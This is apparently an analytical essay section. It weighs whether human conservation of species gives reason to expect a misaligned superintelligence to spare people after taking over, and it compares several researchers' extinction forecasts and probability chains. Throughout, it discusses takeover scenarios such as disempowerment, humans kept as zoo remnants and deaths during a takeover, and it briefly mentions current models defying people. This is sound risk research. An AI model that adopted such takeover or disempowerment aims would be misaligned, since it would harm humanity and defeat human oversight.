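A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question, using how often something happened in them as a first estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff assembled several reference classes for the danger from superhuman AI. One consists of species that arrived with new abilities. He used the share of other species they drove to extinction as a guide to the chance that AI would do the same to humans.

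His estimates for a fifty-year period run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. The 67% is the share of megafauna genera (groups of closely related large animals) that died out after humans reached them. Counting species instead of genera gives 50%.

He then considered that humans may be unusual. There are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and as far as he knows the others haven't driven anything extinct. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25% per great ape species, and dividing it by about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The same extinctions of mammoths and giant sloths therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of 450, depending on which living animals count as relevantly like an AI.

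The method of averaging matters nearly as much. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.11% is about 25%. Freitas-Groff's method, the geometric mean of the odds, would give about 3%, because a very small number lowers a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average.

Dividing by eight seems wrong for a forecast that starts from an AI takeover. Gorillas never gained power over other species, so their record isn't evidence of what a dominant species does with such power. It would be relevant to whether an intelligent newcomer becomes dominant. Freitas-Groff quotes a related point by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

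If the other apes are left out, the figures are much higher. As well as the 50% and 67%, the document estimates that about a third of large and medium-sized mammal species disappeared after humans arrived, and projects that 16% of all mammal species will be lost within a century, based on their current status. Even these figures may be too low for an AI, since many animals have survived only because people have not yet had a use for their habitats, and an AI that kept expanding would leave fewer such places.

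They may also be too high, because ancient hunters ate many of the large animals they wiped out, and an AI wouldn't need to eat humans. Freitas-Groff considers this difference but sets it aside, arguing that disease, predation and over-harvesting are all cases of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. That makes the reference class more useful for predicting what an indifferent AI would do than what an AI that cares slightly about humans would do, and the dispute is about the AI that cares slightly.

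Changing the reference class widens the disagreement further. For extinction threats that scientists can estimate with some data, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, his weighted mean is about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of his figure for newly capable species. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers another reference class, powerful agents with conflicting goals, and argues that they usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. That class might describe people and early AIs quite well, but after a takeover only one side is powerful. Yudkowsky's billionaire who won't hand over $77 is in effect a reference class too.

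Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exercise still shows which cases a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his data, the more weight a forecaster gives to what humans did to animals, the more worried about AI they should be. Conservation, which some people cite as a reason for hope, is the most hopeful part of what is otherwise one of the most alarming precedents available.

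### Before and after a takeover

Published forecasts are hard to compare because some of them give the overall chance of disaster, while others assume an AI takeover has happened and estimate what follows. In the simplest case, where AI could cause extinction only by taking over,

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

The conservation precedent affects almost entirely the last term, the chance that everyone dies after a takeover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 30% and the chance that everyone then dies is 90%, so the overall risk of extinction is 27%. If the precedent raises the chance of being spared after a takeover from 10% to 16%, the overall risk falls to about 25%. The chance that people lose control of their future remains 30%.

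Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected some overall estimates of the risk from AI in September. They run from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher). Some people who give such numbers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton describes these estimates as gut feelings.

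Soares's estimate is near the top of the range. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news report citing The Times, quotes him putting the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. If extinction comes through takeover, its probability is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover kills everyone, so he must put both at 95% or higher. The report also says that Hinton and the heads of several AI companies share his view because they signed a statement about reducing the risk of extinction, but Hinton's own estimate is far lower.

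At the other end, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8% that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The conservation precedent can't change the 2.6% much, because people living in an AI's nature reserve would be disempowered, and the figure already includes that outcome.

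### Greenblatt's chain of estimates

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, from September 2025, give the most detailed published estimate of what happens after a takeover. He starts with the danger that an AI's industry makes the Earth unlivable. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give

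0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, one that gets over a thousandth of the AI's concern, and some chance that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly. These bring the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity down to about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone to 15%.

He then adds about 4% to the chance of extinction because an AI might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% because the fighting during the takeover might kill everyone. This brings the total close to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll across all cases is about half of humanity.

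Conservation is most relevant to the 85% chance that a small motive exists. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt attributes the possible motive to the AI's own preferences or to deals with aliens and other outside parties, and he doesn't derive the number from seed banks. Human conduct mainly supports the first source, the AI's own preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that his 85% already includes a likelihood ratio of 1.75 for the precedent. Without it, the estimate would be about 76%, and the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would fall from 68% to 61%.

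The reader who gave a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even slightly would need a likelihood ratio of about 40 to get from 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, to 85%. In the invented example, the ratio couldn't rise above 4 even if it were certain that people and AIs shared the same causes. A disagreement this large must have other sources, mainly different views about what training does to an AI's aims and whether aliens would pay for human survival.

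### Levin, Nesov, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Levin's overall estimates, which don't assume a takeover, are a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He says these estimates imply that about 89% of people would die if there were a takeover.

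One can reproduce the 89% by treating the 8% and the 29% as all the takeovers, and assuming that the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average:

(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

On that reading, hardly any takeovers are nearly bloodless. If ten of the 63 points were takeovers in which the AI disarmed people but otherwise left them alone, the figure would drop to 33/47, or 70%. When people cite conservation, they are arguing about whether such takeovers are likely.

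Levin's precedents are wars, pandemics and plane crashes, not conservation. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as most of these arguments suppose. When today's models defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. Sparing humans might take only a billionth of an AI's resources, but that matters only if the AI weighs what it wants against what it gives up. This warning is fair for early AIs but less convincing for a system that has managed to take over the world and has to run it afterwards.

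Nesov expects people to survive without power. He puts the chance of extinction at about 20% and the chance of humans getting a large part of the universe at 2%, which leaves nearly 80% for survival without power. These estimates don't assume a takeover, but assuming one would hardly change them, because he already thinks humans will almost certainly end up with very little.

Of these forecasts, Nesov's draws on conservation most directly. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* claims that endangered species are the ones that are hard to protect, which fits the vaquita and the orangutan. It fits the many neglected frogs and plants only because Nesov counts people's ignorance of a species as a difficulty. That is reasonable here, since a superintelligence would hardly be unaware of humans.

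He also has a reason to think the human case is relevant. The first AIs as capable as people might be afraid of building something smarter that didn't share their aims, and hold back until they knew how to do it safely. A later superintelligence would then inherit the aims of AIs that had learned from human writing. This would raise r in the example. One commenter thought such a delay unlikely, because an AI might not be attached to its current values and might welcome a smarter successor with different ones.

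Yudkowsky and Soares accept more of the precedent than their forecast suggests. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that an AI wouldn't kill humans if it liked having them around, as people like having horses, and liked them more than anything it could make out of their bodies. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

The two would also reject the inference that an AI that cares slightly about people would spare them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a hypothetical AI with millions of small preferences, including one for free people to get what they want, and lists ways this could go wrong. The AI might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions,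 and the list doesn't show how common such failures would be. Nesov assigns a probability of only about 1% to futures that change humanity into something people wouldn't have wanted.

Even so, *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* qualifies the expectation that a superintelligence will kill us with "but only mostly". If aliens bought its records of people and ran copies of them in a zoo, those copies could debate whether everyone had really died.

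That debate would affect the forecasts, because the forecasters classify outcomes differently. Suppose an AI killed nearly everyone and kept 5,000 people in a healthy breeding colony, which a conservation agency might regard as a success. Levin would put this in the same category as extinction. Greenblatt wouldn't, though he would count the other 8.3 billion as deaths. If the AI instead copied everyone's minds into computers against their will, Greenblatt would count them all as dead unless they would have accepted it on reflection.

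### The disanalogies together

The table shows which step of the hopeful inference each difference between the two cases affects.

| Disanalogy | Premise it touches | Direction | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concern grew out of life in small social groups, while an AI's aims come from training | The AI may care slightly | Against survival | The difference is certain, but its effect on kindness is disputed |
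| AIs learn from human writing | The AI may care slightly | For survival | Weak, since nobody has tested whether models would spare powerless people at a small loss to themselves |
| No petitioners, courts or voters remain after a takeover | Concern is why species survive | Against survival | Good evidence that they matter in the United States, with no measure of what would remain without them |
| One AI may own everything | Concern is why species survive | Against survival if that AI is indifferent | Sound reasoning, but nobody knows how many AIs would share power |
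| Several AIs may race one another | Keeping humans costs little | Against survival | Plausible, though the AIs might make binding agreements |
| Humans can say what they want | The AI may therefore keep them | Slightly for survival, and more for a decent life | Mixed, since governments have often ignored people who objected |
| Humans could fight back or build a rival AI | Keeping humans costs little | Against survival early on | Good reasons to think the danger fades as the AI grows |
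| An AI could command far more resources than people do | Keeping humans costs little | For survival | Strong for a patient AI in the long run, weak for its first year or two |
| An AI could store, copy or redesign people | The AI may therefore keep them | Changes what being kept means | Speculative, though people already do simpler versions of this to animals |
| An AI's values might never change | The AI may therefore keep them | For survival if it starts out caring, against if it doesn't | Technically plausible, but an AI might not want it |
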